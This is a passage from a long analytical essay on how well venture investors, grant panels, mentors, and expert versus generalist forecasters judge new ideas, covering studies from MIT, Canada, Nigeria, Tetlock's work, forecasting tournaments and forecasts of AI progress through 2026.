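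Investors can also lose less on bad ideas by testing them before funding them in full. Kerr and colleagues give the example of a project that costs $110 and has a 1% chance of being worth $10,000. Its average value is $100, so it isn't worth funding. Suppose a test has a 10% chance of a good result, and the project then has a 10% chance of success. After a bad result, it has none. A project that passes is worth $1,000 on average, or $890 after paying the $110. Since only one project in ten passes, the investor should buy the test if it costs less than $89.

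An investor who can pay for such a test can judge the result instead of the initial idea. This approach suits web companies, which can put a crude version of a product online and see whether anyone uses it. It works badly for a new way of producing renewable energy, where the first convincing test may be a full-sized plant. Khosla's preference for naive founders who just try things therefore makes more sense in software than in energy.

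### First scores and later returns

Kerr and colleagues also obtained records from a successful venture firm that had invested more than $1 billion over a decade. Its partners had scored each venture when the firm first invested. The correlation between these scores and the eventual return multiples was only 0.1. Ventures that later returned more than three times the investment had received much the same scores as those that lost money. For deals that a group of angel investors had funded with their own money, the correlation was below 0.1.

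Such figures cover only the ventures that the firm chose, and the rejected ventures might have scored far lower. The figures therefore don't show that investors can't tell good ventures from bad ones, though many people read them that way. Suppose that scores and outcomes both follow bell curves, with a correlation of 0.3 across all ventures, and that a firm funds the 2% with the highest scores. The correlation among the funded ventures would be only about 0.1, but they would be nearly five times as likely as a random venture to be among the best 1%.

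There is no evidence that this firm had that much skill, and returns are highly skewed, unlike a bell curve. The example shows only that a correlation of 0.1 among funded ventures is compatible with useful judgement. Partners may be able to reduce 200 ventures to a good shortlist and still be unable to tell which company on it will be the next Google. To find out whether they can pick a good shortlist, someone has to follow the ventures they didn't like.

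### Following the ventures that judges disliked

The Venture Mentoring Service at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) gives free advice to people connected with the university who have an idea for a business, and it turns almost nobody away. A staff member writes a short, standard summary of each idea and sends it to all the active mentors, who are experienced entrepreneurs and executives. The mentors say whether they would like to work with the venture, without having met the founders. An average idea attracts about 6 of the 144 mentors who see it.

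Scott, Shu and Lubynsky (2015), in *Are “Better” Ideas More Likely to Succeed?*, followed 652 of these ventures. The founders never learned how many mentors had been interested, and each got a team of two to four mentors regardless, so the mentors' initial interest was unlikely to affect a venture's success directly. About 22% of the ventures eventually had regular sales. Ventures that drew one standard deviation more interest from mentors were 3.8 percentage points more likely to get there.

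The mentors' judgement was useful only for some technologies. *Entrepreneurial Uncertainty and Expert Evaluation*, the version published in 2020, covers 537 ventures and 251 experts. The experts could tell better ventures from worse ones in hardware, energy, life sciences and medical devices, but not in consumer products, consumer web and mobile services, or business software. Scott and colleagues suggest that a medical device stays tied to the research or patent behind it, whereas the founders of a web company may end up selling something quite different from what the mentors read about. Airbnb and Theranos fit this pattern, though two cases are weak evidence.

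Scott and colleagues divided the mentors of research-intensive ventures into those who had spent most of their careers in the venture's sector and those who hadn't. The outsiders' interest in a venture strongly predicted its sales, but the insiders' interest did not.

However, an average venture had about 110 outside mentors and only 30 inside ones. If each mentor's opinion contains the same amount of random error, averaging 30 opinions leaves nearly twice as much error as averaging 110. When Scott and colleagues counted anyone with some experience in the sector as an insider, the groups were almost equal in size and they could no longer detect a difference between them. The outsiders were also experienced in business and mostly came from other technical industries. These results suggest that a large group of business people can judge a medical device reasonably well without having worked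 on one, but they don't establish that industry knowledge is a handicap.

The mentors' interest also no longer predicted sales among the ventures that later won professional funding. This group had only about 120 ventures, but selection would produce the same pattern at the venture firm.

### Inventors in Canada

The Canadian Innovation Centre in Waterloo, Ontario, evaluated more than 13,000 inventions between 1976 and 2000 for inventors who paid a modest fee. Its analysts, mostly engineers, spent five to seven hours on each one. They compared it with similar inventions in the centre's library, rated it on 37 criteria, such as likely profit and technical performance, and gave it an overall grade from A to E. They generally gave a D or an E to an invention with a critical flaw on even one criterion.

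Åstebro and Koehler (2007), in *Calibration Accuracy of a Judgmental Process that Predicts the Commercial Success*, telephoned inventors to ask whether they had ever sold the product. The researchers counted a grade of C or better as an endorsement. The first column of the table covers inventions submitted between 1989 and 1993, and the second is derived from the paper's grades and outcomes for a later group.

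| | 1989–1993 | 1994–2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Inventions | 559 | 465 |
| Inventions that reached the market | 60 | 40 |
| Hit rate | 75% | 35% |
| False alarm rate | 21% | 15% |
| Share of endorsed inventions that reached the market | 30% | 18% |
| Share of all verdicts that were correct | 79% | 81% |

In the earlier group, the analysts did well on a hard task. Of the 28 inventions that got an A, 71% reached the market, compared with 1% of the 70 that got an E. Unlike Goldberg's models of clinicians, a statistical model of these analysts did no better than the analysts themselves, probably because their fixed routine had already made them consistent.

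The later results are much less impressive. The analysts had become more cautious and gave only two As. They missed 26 of the 40 successful inventions, yet the share of correct verdicts rose slightly. So few inventions succeeded that someone who rejected them all would have been right 89% of the time in the first period and 91% in the second.

A related result has the same problem. Astebro and Elhedhli (2006), in *The effectiveness of simple decision heuristics*, described the analysts' method with a simple rule that counts an invention's good and bad points separately. The rule correctly predicted 86.0% of outcomes in new data. It may well be useful, but that figure doesn't show it, because rejecting every invention would probably have scored at least as well.

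The inventors also knew their grades, so some may have given up because of a D. Reaching the market is a weak measure of success. Among the inventions that reached it, the typical return was 26% for those graded A or B and −13% for those graded C.

### A business-plan contest in Nigeria

Judges did much worse in YouWiN!, a Nigerian government competition for entrepreneurs aged 40 or under. It attracted 23,844 applications in 2011 and gave 1,200 winners an average of almost $50,000 each. Twenty judges with local business knowledge scored ten aspects of each plan, including its overall promise, without seeing the applicants' names. They usually spent 30 to 45 minutes on each plan.

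McKenzie and Sansone, in *Predicting Entrepreneurial Success is Hard*, compared the scores with how more than 2,000 of the applicants were doing three years later. They analysed winners and losers separately because the prize money helped firms to survive and grow. The scores didn't predict which losers would still be in business, how many people they would employ, or how much they would sell or earn. Among the winners, higher scores went with slightly more employees, but the link was no longer significant after allowing for the size of the grant.

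The judges gave the winners very different scores, from 30 to 91 out of 100, and the firms' results varied just as widely. One of the ten marks, for the applicant's ability to manage, predicted all four outcomes among the losers but none among the winners, so it may not be very useful. The mark for overall promise, which gave the judges the most freedom to use their intuition, predicted nothing useful in either group.

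Economists did a little better with a short list of facts about the applicants, such as age, sex and performance on a reasoning test. Their models still explained less than 15% of the variation in employment, sales and profits. A funder could hardly use some of these facts, since favouring men because their firms grew faster would be discrimination. McKenzie and Sansone also tried three kinds of machine learning on 566 possible predictors, with no noticeable improvement on average. Their best models typically identified about 20% of the firms that ended up in the top tenth, about twice the share expected from picking a tenth of the firms at random.

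Much of the contrast with Canada probably comes from who was in each pool. Anyone who paid the fee could have an invention assessed in Waterloo, however weak it was. In Nigeria, the organisers cut the field to 6,000 applicants and sent them on a four-day course before the judges saw any full plans. Investors, like scientific reviewers, seem better at removing weak ideas than at ranking the ones that remain. But the outcomes being predicted also differed, and it may be easier to predict whether someone will sell a gadget than how large a firm will grow.

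### Specialist firms and theatre audiences

In 2009, Paul Gompers, Anna Kovner and Josh Lerner compared venture firms that invest in a single industry with those that invest in many. They counted an investment as a success if the company went public or another company bought it. Firms whose individual partners specialised in an industry did better than generalist firms, partly because the generalists put money into the wrong industries at the wrong times and partly because they chose worse companies within each industry.

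The second reason is fairly direct evidence that industry knowledge helps investors choose companies. It isn't conclusive, because a specialist in medical devices also hears about the best device companies first and can help them more after investing, and founders who have a choice may prefer an investor who understands their product.

An investor's past success is poor evidence of judgement, because it may come from these advantages instead. Nanda, Samila and Sorenson found in *The Persistent Effect of Initial Success* that each additional company that goes public among a venture firm's first ten investments predicts a rate of public offerings up to 8% higher among its later investments, though the effect fades. Early success came largely from investing in the right places at the right times, which firms didn't keep doing. But it gave them better access to deals, which lasted, and they went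 on to invest at later stages and alongside more partners, so early luck can lead to a long record of success.

The public also funds new projects, through websites such as Kickstarter. Ethan Mollick and Ramana Nanda (2016) asked theatre experts to assess proposed productions from the site and compared their choices with what the public had funded. The two groups agreed somewhat more than half the time, more often than chance would explain. When they disagreed, the public had usually funded a production that the experts would have rejected.

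The productions that only the public liked turned out about as well as those that both groups liked. That suggests the experts would have missed some good projects. It doesn't show that the public was more discerning, because most of the productions the public refused to fund had no results to compare. Like the laypeople in Berg's circus study, theatregoers also had the advantage of predicting their own tastes, which would not help them judge a blood-testing machine.

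### Lists of missed investments

Unlike most investors, Bessemer Venture Partners publishes an "anti-portfolio" of famous companies that it turned down. The list includes Google, Apple, eBay, Airbnb and FedEx. Bessemer says it rejected FedEx seven times.

Bessemer's list shows that experienced and successful investors miss some of the best companies they see. Comparing it with the firm's successful investments could give a rough hit rate for famous companies, but it doesn't show how many bad companies the firm correctly turned down. An average firm that rejected 196 ventures a year for 40 years would have rejected 7,840, and 25 famous mistakes would be 0.3% of them. Those mistakes might still have cost the firm more than all its bad investments combined. The list also leaves out promising companies that died because nobody funded them. The explanations come from people who already know the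 outcome, so they tend to be humorous and may not give the reasons that mattered at the time.

Lyonnet and Stern looked more systematically for missed investments. They used French administrative records, which cover new firms whether or not venture capitalists backed them, to train an algorithm to predict how well each firm would do. Venture capitalists had funded some firms that the algorithm could predict would do badly and passed over others that it could predict would do well.

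The investors tended to choose founders who resembled successful ones, such as highly educated men in Paris with high-technology firms. These traits were more common among the best performers, but the investors gave them too much weight. Experience could lead to this mistake, by teaching investors a true pattern that they then rely on too heavily, but a less experienced investor who had learned the same pattern from newspapers could easily make it too. The algorithm's task was easier than that of the Nigerian models, because nobody had removed the weakest firms first. The algorithm may also be better at predicting solid growth than at finding the one company in a thousand that pays for all the others.

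## Experts and generalist forecasters compared

Forecasting tournaments provide a fairer track record than grant panels or venture firms, because people commit to their forecasts in advance and the organisers score every question. They have also let researchers compare domain experts with superforecasters.

### Tetlock's test of political experts

In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that highly respected analysts disagreed about something as basic as how the cold war was going, as Harford recounts in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (2026). From 1987 to 2003 he collected numerical forecasts from people who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living. He published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the source of the figures Khosla quoted about 284 experts and 28,000 predictions. A typical question had three possible answers, such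 as a country's economic growth staying about the same, going up or going down. Someone who knew nothing could give each answer a one-third chance.

Tetlock scored two skills separately. For yes-or-no questions, the Brier score splits up like this:

Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + b(1 − b)

Calibration error is small if the events to which a forecaster gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Discrimination is large if the forecaster gives high probabilities to the events that happen and low ones to the rest. The last term depends only on b, the share of events that happen, so no forecaster can change it. The earlier forecaster who gave a boom a 5% chance every year was perfectly calibrated but had no discrimination, and scored 0.05 × 0.95, or about 0.05.

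*Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019) reports that many of Tetlock's experts did worse than chance, and that all did worse than simple rules such as extending each case's recent trend. Statistical models did better than those rules. This isn't very surprising, because people who forecast politics get little of the quick, clear feedback they need to develop reliable intuition.

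The best-known finding is Tetlock's, that specialists forecast no better in their own area than "dilettantes" did. The dilettantes were also experts, with doctorates, who were forecasting outside their precise area. Undergraduates did far worse than either group. Tetlock defined "dilettantes" only in the last appendix of his book, and many people remember the finding as a victory for well-read amateurs. This is also how technicalities and Yagudin (2022), who reviewed the research for the consultancy Arb Research in *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, had remembered it until one of them checked the book.

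A specialist on Africa could forecast Russian politics about as well as a specialist on Russia, but a student could not. General training in thinking about politics seems to have helped, while further specialisation added little, much as Camerer and Johnson found in clinical work.

Credentials, years of experience and access to secret information made almost no difference to the accuracy of Tetlock's experts. Their style of thinking mattered more. He called the less accurate experts hedgehogs, who "know one big thing" and stretch it to cover new cases. The more accurate were foxes, who "know many small things" and doubt their own forecasting ability. Foxes tended to give moderate probabilities and to revise them.

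This suggests that people who produce unconventional ideas may not be the best judges of them. Wegener, Semmelweis and Pauling each spent years extending one big idea, as hedgehogs do. According to Kokotajlo, Tetlock thinks hedgehogs are useful because they build detailed theories and raise questions, which foxes can then weigh against each other. A funder might reasonably want hedgehogs to apply for grants and foxes to review the applications.

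### Whether superforecasters beat intelligence analysts by 30%

Superforecasters became famous through a tournament run from 2011 to 2015 by IARPA, a US government agency that funds research for the intelligence services. Five teams gave probabilities for hundreds of events, mostly between a month and a year ahead. One question was whether a violent incident in the South China Sea in 2013 would kill at least one person. The organisers chose questions for which a reasonable probability was between 10% and 90%.

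Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers ran the winning team, the Good Judgment Project, and recruited thousands of volunteers online. Each year they named the most accurate 2% "superforecasters" and put them in teams with each other. About 70% of superforecasters kept that rank the following year, compared with the roughly 2% expected if accuracy were pure luck. Superforecasters forecasting 300 days ahead were more accurate than ordinary volunteers forecasting 100 days ahead.

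These generalist forecasters knew a lot. The best of them scored higher than the others on political knowledge and intelligence, and more than half of all the volunteers had some postgraduate training. Their success is good evidence that well-informed people who track their own mistakes can forecast well, but it offers little support for the idea that ignorance of a subject is an advantage.

In November 2013 the columnist David Ignatius reported in *The Washington Post* that the project's top forecasters had done about 30% better than the average for intelligence analysts who could read intercepted messages. Other writers repeated the figure and said that superforecasters had beaten the CIA. People usually cite a 2015 study by IARPA's programme manager Seth Goldstein and colleagues for the figure, but that study made a different comparison.

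Goldstein and colleagues used 139 questions from 2013–14 to compare intelligence analysts with thousands of the project's volunteers, only a few dozen of whom were superforecasters. The analysts traded contracts in a prediction market inside the intelligence services. Each contract paid out if an event happened, so its price served as a collective estimate of the event's probability. A method called All Surveys Logit combined the volunteers' forecasts. The combined forecast had an average Brier score of about 0.15, against 0.23 for the analysts' market, an improvement of 34.7% when calculated from the unrounded scores.

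Much of this advantage may have come from the arithmetic used to combine the forecasts. All Surveys Logit combines the volunteers' latest forecasts, giving more weight to people with a good record, relevant expertise and promising results on psychological tests. It then pushes the combined probability towards 0 or 1. For example, if the weighted forecast is 70%, the odds are 7 to 3, and squaring them gives 49 to 9, or about 84%. The actual method chose the size of the push to fit earlier data. The push makes sense when forecasters have different evidence, because if several people each reach 70% from different evidence, the combined probability should be higher than 70%.

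The same volunteers did much worse under some other methods. According to technicalities and Yagudin, volunteers trading in their own market did about as well as the analysts did in theirs, and the plain average of volunteers' forecasts was notably worse than the analysts' market. Goldstein and colleagues also picked the project's best method after seeing the results, although several others came within 2% of it. technicalities and Yagudin suspect that combining the analysts' forecasts in the same way would have improved them too, but nobody has tried it.

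It's also unclear how much the analysts knew about the subjects they were forecasting. Christian Ruhl, who co-wrote a white paper on forecasting for government, pointed out in a comment on the review that intelligence analysts are usually specialists, while the questions covered a wide range of topics. For example, a specialist on the Horn of Africa may have been forecasting the price of the rouble.

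In a reply, Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler of Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, accepted much of this. They said they had no data on whether any individual superforecaster beat any individual analyst, and that loose wording on their website had added to the confusion. But the following year the project ran a market for superforecasters only, which did about as well as All Surveys Logit on the same questions. That method had beaten the analysts' market by 34.7% the year before, so they regard this as the closest available comparison of the two markets.

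That argument is reasonable but indirect, because it combines results from different years and treats a difference too small to detect as no difference. It also compares the best 2% of a large crowd with analysts who weren't selected for accuracy. A fairer comparison would use the best 2% of analysts too. The results suggest that a well-run crowd of amateurs and academics, without secret information, can match or beat a crowd of professionals whose forecasts are poorly combined. This matters to anyone running an intelligence service, but it doesn't show that generalists have better judgement than experts.

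Better comparisons are scarce. In the study that technicalities and Yagudin rated best, forecasters and health professionals did about equally well. Only an unpublished extension of another study compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts, and the forecasters had an advantage of about 3%. Warren Hatch of Good Judgment objected that most of the research in the review didn't include superforecasters. He is right, which leaves the popular claim with even less support. The reviewers also guessed that expertise might matter more in technical fields such as machine learning, and a large tournament tested this later that year.

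### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 89 superforecasters and 80 experts about threats to humanity, including AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. According to Williams, the institute found the experts partly through organisations that work on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a similar disaster). The experts weren't typical of their professions, and some were quite junior. Eight of the 14 specialists in biological risk were graduate students.

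Participants first made forecasts alone, then joined teams that discussed the questions and wrote up the best arguments on each side. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had an answer. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from chance. Both groups were far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public, whose average score would have ranked at about the third percentile of participants.

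However, individual participants in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which was perhaps enough to beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule. Tetlock's experts had failed to beat similar rules two decades earlier.

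The two groups nearly tied overall, but how they compared varied widely by subject. The first four rows of the table, which concern AI, show the probability each group gave to what happened. The last two rows show each group's median forecast for 2024.

| Question | Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI score on MATH (competition problems) | Higher than expected | 21.4% | 9.3% |
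| AI score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | Higher than expected | 25% | 7.2% |
| AI score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | Higher than expected | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| AI gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad | July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity | $7.50 per kg | $3.50 | $4.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured from the air | 0.01 million tonnes | 0.60 | 0.32 |

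On average, experts gave the four AI outcomes a 24.6% chance and superforecasters gave them 9.7%. All four outcomes depended on whether language models kept improving quickly, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than four. Treating them as independent would overstate the experts' advantage, making the combined result about 65 times as likely under their forecasts as under the superforecasters'. The experts were still clearly less wrong about AI, though they also thought each outcome would probably not happen.

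Both experts and superforecasters overestimated progress in climate technology, but the experts were further off. Their median forecast for carbon capture was 60 times the real figure, compared with 32 times for the superforecasters.

In both subjects, specialists expected more change in their own field than generalists did. This made them more accurate in AI, where the change happened, and less accurate in climate technology, where it didn't. The experts may have been more willing to believe in progress, rather than better at judging which technologies were about to advance. Two fields are too few to settle this, especially since different people answered the questions in each. Citing only the AI results as proof that experts forecast better leaves out the field where they did worse.

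Hadshar (2023) reports in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* that only nine AI specialists estimated when an advanced AI system would exist, defined as one that could pass a set of tests including a two-hour conversation and an Atari game. Their median answer was 2046, and the superforecasters' was 2060. During the tournament, the superforecasters' estimates moved closer together, while the specialists' spread out.

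The two groups disagreed most about the distant future. In a survey after the tournament, the median superforecaster put the chance that disease would wipe out humanity by 2100 at 0.012%, while the median of seven biological-risk experts was 1.01%, more than 80 times as high. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion barely moved either side, even though participants could earn prizes for persuasive arguments. The results available so far can't settle the dispute, because participants' accuracy on those 38 questions was almost uncorrelated with their views of the long-term risks.

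### Forecasts of AI up to late 2026

AI researchers have sometimes underestimated progress in their own field, but their forecasts in a 2016 survey were about right overall, according to Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*. The survey asked 352 researchers when AI would reach 32 milestones, and six years later the article compared their estimates with what had happened.

AI researchers did much worse at predicting progress in mathematics. In December 2024, over 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences estimated when AI would solve an unsolved mathematical problem comparable to the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions that each carry a $1 million award. The median answer was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of the seven, on the equations that describe how fluids flow. By October, AI had solved hundreds of other important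 open problems, according to *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026).

A median of 2054 is a poor forecast, but a researcher could give it and still think there was a 5% chance of a solution by 2026. The forecast also depends on both how hard the problems are and how fast AI improves, and most people who train neural networks have never worked on fluid equations.

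In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute set up a more regular record, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which collects forecasts from experts, superforecasters and the public over three years. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) covers 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. The experts included 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 staff of policy think tanks. The last two groups, more than half of the experts, came from outside the technical side of AI, and many of them would count as specialists from another field on a question about what a model can do.

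Between August and September 2025, the median LEAP expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. This forecast isn't directly comparable with the much later median of 2054 for a full solution, because substantial help is easier to achieve. Karger, Murphy and colleagues (2025) note in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that most of the panel's forecasts were much more cautious than the warnings of AI company leaders.

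Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who joined the panel in August 2025, compared some of its forecasts with what had happened by October 2026. The forecasts in the first two rows of the table are Todd's own, which were higher than most of the panel's.

| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard maths problems) | 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
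| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming) | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Yearly rate of revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic (superforecasters only) | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

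Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI the most. Experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders came closest, though they were mostly a little too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that whatever the leaders said would happen in six months took six to 18 months.

The ranking of experts relative to superforecasters matches the 2022 tournament, but the leaders' first place is less certain. Experts and superforecasters answered the same questions, whereas leaders made their forecasts in speeches and interviews, often vaguely, and someone has to decide which of these to count. Todd had also argued in March 2025 for a significant chance of human-level AI by 2030, so the results suit the case he was already making. He is open about his own errors, though, including giving only a 7% chance that AI would solve a problem on the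 level of the Millennium Prize Problems by the end of 2027.

Around the start of 2025, 421 people predicted the year's AI progress in a survey by the website AI Digest. They did well, though they didn't run companies. Epoch AI compared their answers with the results and found that their median forecast for the FrontierMath benchmark was 40%, while the actual score was 40.7%. Their forecasts were also close on a test of machine-learning research, but too high on a programming test and too low on a hacking test. Eight months later, with more evidence available, most of the LEAP panel expected a lower FrontierMath score at the end of 2026 than AI reached in 2025.

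Nearly three quarters of these 421 people said they had worked on AI or studied it, mostly for five years or less, so they were largely junior insiders and newcomers. They were also unusually convinced that AI would change the world soon. That belief doesn't explain the group's success, because respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected it later. The group probably succeeded more by following the latest trend on each test. They did badly where they had less data, expecting about half the revenue that AI companies earned and three times as much public concern about technology as pollsters found.

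### Why company leaders came closest

Leaders of AI companies see new models months before anyone else, and they know how much computing power they have ordered for the next ones. They also need to raise money and recruit staff, which gives them reason to promise rapid progress. Either this inside knowledge or this incentive could explain why their forecasts came closest in a period when progress was fast.

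The direction of experts' errors suggests optimism, since people with good information and no bias should be too late about as often as they are too early. In early 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Seven months later, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* judged that even inside Anthropic this would take more like nine to 15 months. Amodei was too early despite having better information about Anthropic's programmers than almost anyone.

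Secret information doesn't seem to have been necessary either. *AI 2027*, a scenario that a small group of forecasters and researchers published in April 2025, described very fast AI progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, two of its writers, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), calculated that events in 2025 had moved at about 65% of the pace the scenario described, and they later raised that estimate to about 75%. The scenario's error was similar in size and direction to the leaders'. Kokotajlo had worked at OpenAI until 2024, so the group had some inside knowledge, but it had no access to the models then in training.

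A leader's forecast can also be partly a plan. A leader who predicts that a company's programmers will soon rely on AI can tell them to use it. This helps forecasts about code at Anthropic come true more than it helps forecasts about mathematics.

The record since 2025 can't show how much each explanation contributes, because when progress is fast, permanent optimists would forecast about as well as well-informed leaders. Only the well-informed would also come closest in slower periods, and AI has had several. Herbert Simon, the psychologist who studied chess masters and helped found AI, predicted in 1965 that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years. In 2016 Elon Musk said that a Tesla would drive itself across the United States by the end of the following year, and none did. On that longer record, insiders who lead a field look like optimists whose timing has recently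 been lucky, though the recent ones may well know some things that Simon did not.

Some bold predictions about AI failed even in 2025. *2025 in AI predictions*, a list of scored forecasts, includes a commentator's failed prediction that an AI agent called Manus would replace half of all white-collar jobs after six more months of improvement. Todd also notes that most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on employment and economic growth so far. The people who expected the most from AI were right about test scores and revenue but wrong about how quickly the rest of the economy would change.

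Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was one of the few people to foresee the breakthrough in mathematics. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called his July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy". Schmidt deserves credit for being right, but one famous correct forecast is weak evidence of good judgement, for the reasons Denrell and Fang gave.

### What forecasting scores reveal about judging ideas

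A low Brier score is a poor guide to whether someone can recognise rare good ideas. In the earlier example, ten of the 1,000 ideas are good. If each judge gives every idea an honest probability, the strict judge gives 29% to the ideas she endorses and 0.6% to the others, while the generous judge gives 11% and 0.4%. A third person, who has no opinion, gives every idea 1%.

| Judge | Good ideas endorsed (of 10) | Brier score |
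|---|---|---|
| No opinion | 0 | 0.0099 |
| Generous | 6 | 0.0093 |
| Strict | 4 | 0.0088 |

The judge who can't tell good ideas from bad ones scores almost as well as the others, because nearly every idea fails and so a low probability is nearly always close to the truth. The strict judge scores best, but an investor whose successes return a hundred times the stake would earn more by following the generous judge. Tournament organisers would need a different scoring rule, or a very large number of questions, to identify the judge who would earn such an investor the most.

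The institute says simple rules did well in the 2022 tournament partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. IARPA avoided this problem by choosing questions whose answers were in doubt, so superforecasters built their reputation on events that had a fair chance of happening within a year. An unconventional idea may have only a 1% chance of being right, and testing it may take thirty years.

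Organisers also write the forecasting questions, and they word them so precisely that nobody can dispute the answer. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) objects that real situations are much messier. With a new idea, working out what to ask is often the hard part. No organiser in 1912 would have asked whether ships would find magnetic stripes on the sea floor by 1966, because nobody yet knew that such stripes would bear on Wegener's theory. Hardy had to see for himself that a letter full of formulas was worth spending an evening on. AI systems now match the best human forecasters on traditional questions, according to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), but researchers don't yet know how far that skill extends to other kinds of question.

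Tournaments occasionally include questions about ideas that most people find implausible, and the Olympiad question was one. In 2022 the experts gave the eventual result an 8.6% chance and the superforecasters gave it 2.3%. Both groups thought it unlikely, but a bet that returned twenty times the stake would have been worth making at the experts' estimate but not at the superforecasters'.

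## Ways to combine expert and outside judgement

Many grant panels average their members' scores, which can lead them to reject an idea that two members think is outstanding. Suppose five judges score two proposals out of 10. All five give the first proposal a 6. The second gets 10, 9, 3, 3 and 3, so it loses with an average of 5.6.

| How the funder combines the scores | Steady proposal | Divisive proposal |
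|---|---|---|
| Mean | 6 | 5.6 |
| Median | 6 | 3 |
| Highest score (one champion is enough to accept) | 6 | 10 |
| Lowest score (one critic is enough to reject) | 6 | 3 |

The divisive proposal wins only if a single champion can decide. Whether it should win depends on why the judges disagree. If they all have the same information and differ only through random error, the mean is the best guide, because errors tend to cancel, and the 10 is probably a fluke. If the two enthusiasts see a merit that the others missed, the mean dilutes what they know, and a champion rule works better. Sometimes it is a critic who sees a flaw that the others missed, and then a veto works better. In 1989, for example, four chemists on a panel might have given cold fusion high scores while a nuclear physicist gave it a 1, and the physicist would have been right.

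### Why new ideas divide judges

Wayne Johnson and Devon Proudfoot reported in 2024 that people disagree more about the value of an idea when it is novel. The University of Utah's *The fate of novel ideas* (2024) describes their five studies. In one, participants rated the novelty of 1,088 businesses pitched on *Shark Tank*, a television programme on which entrepreneurs ask investors for money. Other participants then judged the value of the 250 most novel and 250 least novel pitches, and disagreed more about the novel ones. Audiences at the Sundance Film Festival, which include many critics and film professionals, also disagreed more when a film was more novel.

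Johnson and Proudfoot think people disagree more about new things because they judge a familiar thing by comparing it with similar things that everyone knows. A new thing has fewer obvious comparisons, so different judges choose different ones. Misirlisoy's *Why New Ideas Are Always Controversial* describes a test of this explanation. Hospitality workers disagreed more about how well novel sandwiches would sell than about conventional ones. But when asked about a restaurant specialising in sandwiches that nobody had tried before, the workers disagreed more about the conventional sandwiches.

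Disagreement among raters can count against an idea. In one study, 401 investors saw a graph of other people's ratings of a product. The average rating was always the same, but investors were 18% more likely to back the product when the ratings were close together, because they took disagreement as a sign of risk.

The size of the effect is less clear. Ratings of the novel *Shark Tank* pitches were only 7.28% more variable, which would seldom change which of two ideas wins. In *We already knew there's a bias against creativity*, Johnson tells Swift in an interview that across all the studies, about 75% of highly creative ideas would divide people more than the average uncreative idea does. Both figures can be right, because a small difference can be very consistent. But Boudreau and colleagues found no extra disagreement about very novel proposals at the medical school. Medical researchers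 may share enough training to make the same comparisons. If so, disagreement would be a bigger problem for panels that mix experts with outsiders.

Johnson advises decision-makers to ask what each judge is comparing the idea with, and to give most weight to those whose comparison fits best. In 2010 he led an American army unit that cleared roadside bombs in Afghanistan, and he proposed that soldiers leave their vehicles and look for the bombs by eye. Some people called the plan brilliant, while others thought he would be dead within two weeks. Some of the doubters were thinking of Iraq, where many bombs contained metal and the army's detectors worked well. In Afghanistan, fighters buried home-made explosives that the detectors tended to miss. By Johnson's account, the new tactics worked far better, though the army took five years to teach them everywhere. This is a single success recalled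 by the man who proposed the plan, but asking judges about their comparisons takes very little effort.

Scientists who decide what to fund seem to like some disagreement among reviewers. Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023), in *Choose Your Moments*, showed biomedical researchers real project abstracts with invented review scores and asked them to rank four projects at a time. The researchers would accept an average score 0.1 points lower in exchange for an increase of 1 in the variance, which is the mean squared distance of the scores from their average. The divisive proposal's scores have a variance of 10.2 and the steady proposal's have none, so the disagreement is worth about one point. That raises the divisive proposal from 5.6 to 6.6, above the steady proposal.

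The researchers who worked closest to a project's subject had the strongest preference for projects that divided reviewers. Close experts may therefore score proposals harshly but still be willing to take a chance when choosing between them. Carson and colleagues calculate that following these experts' preferences would reverse about 10% of funding decisions when money is tight. Their experiment measured scientists' preferences, so it doesn't show whether divisive projects turn out better. Testing that would require individual reviewers' scores for funded projects, which the NIH has refused to share.

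### How many judges should have to say yes

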